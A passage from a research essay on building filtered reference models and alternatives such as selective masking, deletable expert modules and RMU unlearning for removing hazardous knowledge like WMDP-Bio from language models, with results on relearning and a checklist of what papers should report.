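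Masking also weakens the ordinary weights. In the Wikipedia experiment, with a 254-million-parameter model, it reduced performance on general knowledge by as much as a 5% or 6% cut in training compute would. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the loss was equivalent to a 38% cut, compared with 7% for the weak filter, so a masked reference has its own form of over-removal. Even the larger model had less than a twenty-fifth as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues' models. It was too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP-Bio, so the evidence consists of prediction errors and relearning speed.

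Roland and colleagues extend the evidence to models with 5 billion parameters. Their method gives each subject a separate module that the developer can switch off, and its results stayed close to those of filtering at every size they tested. When half of the labels were missing, it left the model with the equivalent of 60% of an unfiltered model's training on the forbidden subjects, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues still regard filtering as the best standard when the labels are complete, and they don't know how later training, such as training to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

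Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, apply a similar idea to models that are already trained. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. They add new experts, move as much of the target knowledge as they can into these experts, and then delete them. Because some knowledge stays behind, they also apply a light round of RMU. This treatment lowered a Qwen3.5 model's score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 32.4%, and 250 million tokens of ordinary further training raised it to 42.8%. With RMU alone, the same training raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%. These are good results for an unlearning method, but a model treated this way would itself need a reference model for comparison.

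The main objection to all such methods is that the resulting model has still trained on the target. With selective masking, the ordinary weights are used in every prediction about target text, even when that text can't change them, and in the Spanish test both languages updated the weights that represent individual words. In Roland and colleagues' main experiments, about half of the labelled target batches updated the shared weights by design. Deleting part of a network can also leave damage that a filtered model wouldn't have. In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model at first relearned biology faster than an equally weak model trained with the weak filter, and Shilov and colleagues think some of the knowledge may have been erased only superficially.

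To show that a masked model is an acceptable substitute for a model that never saw the target, a builder has to compare the two, but the builder doesn't have the second model. Small experiments with perfect labels make the comparison possible. In those experiments, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's error on Spanish was almost the same as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. This is encouraging, but it isn't enough to justify using a masked model as the only reference for a much larger model.

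The masked model makes more sense as an additional reference, trained with the same labels as the filtered model. If it scores clearly lower than the filtered model on the target and equally well on permitted subjects, text that the filter missed has probably taught the filtered model something about the target. If it scores lower on everything, the comparison provides little evidence about leakage.

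### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a comparison with a filtered reference only if they know how the reference was made and tested. A paper that uses such a reference should report at least the following.

1. The filter's recall, with its uncertainty and the way the researchers drew the sample, including whether they labelled any documents that passed the filter.
2. The languages in which the researchers searched for target text, and how well the filter worked in each. If they checked only English, the recall figure applies only to English.
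3. The reference's scores on multiple-choice and cloze questions, next to those of an unfiltered model with the same training recipe. Scores on neighbouring permitted subjects belong here too.
4. The text that replaced what the filter removed, including its amount, its source and any repetition. If the replacement documents had matched the keyword list before a classifier approved them, the paper should state this.
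5. The tested model's result against every reference, with the number of training runs behind each. For the unlearned model that scored 34% on the cloze test, the paper would report that unlearning removed between a fifth and a third of the removable score, along with the scores behind that range. If both filters used the same keyword list, that belongs in the same paragraph.
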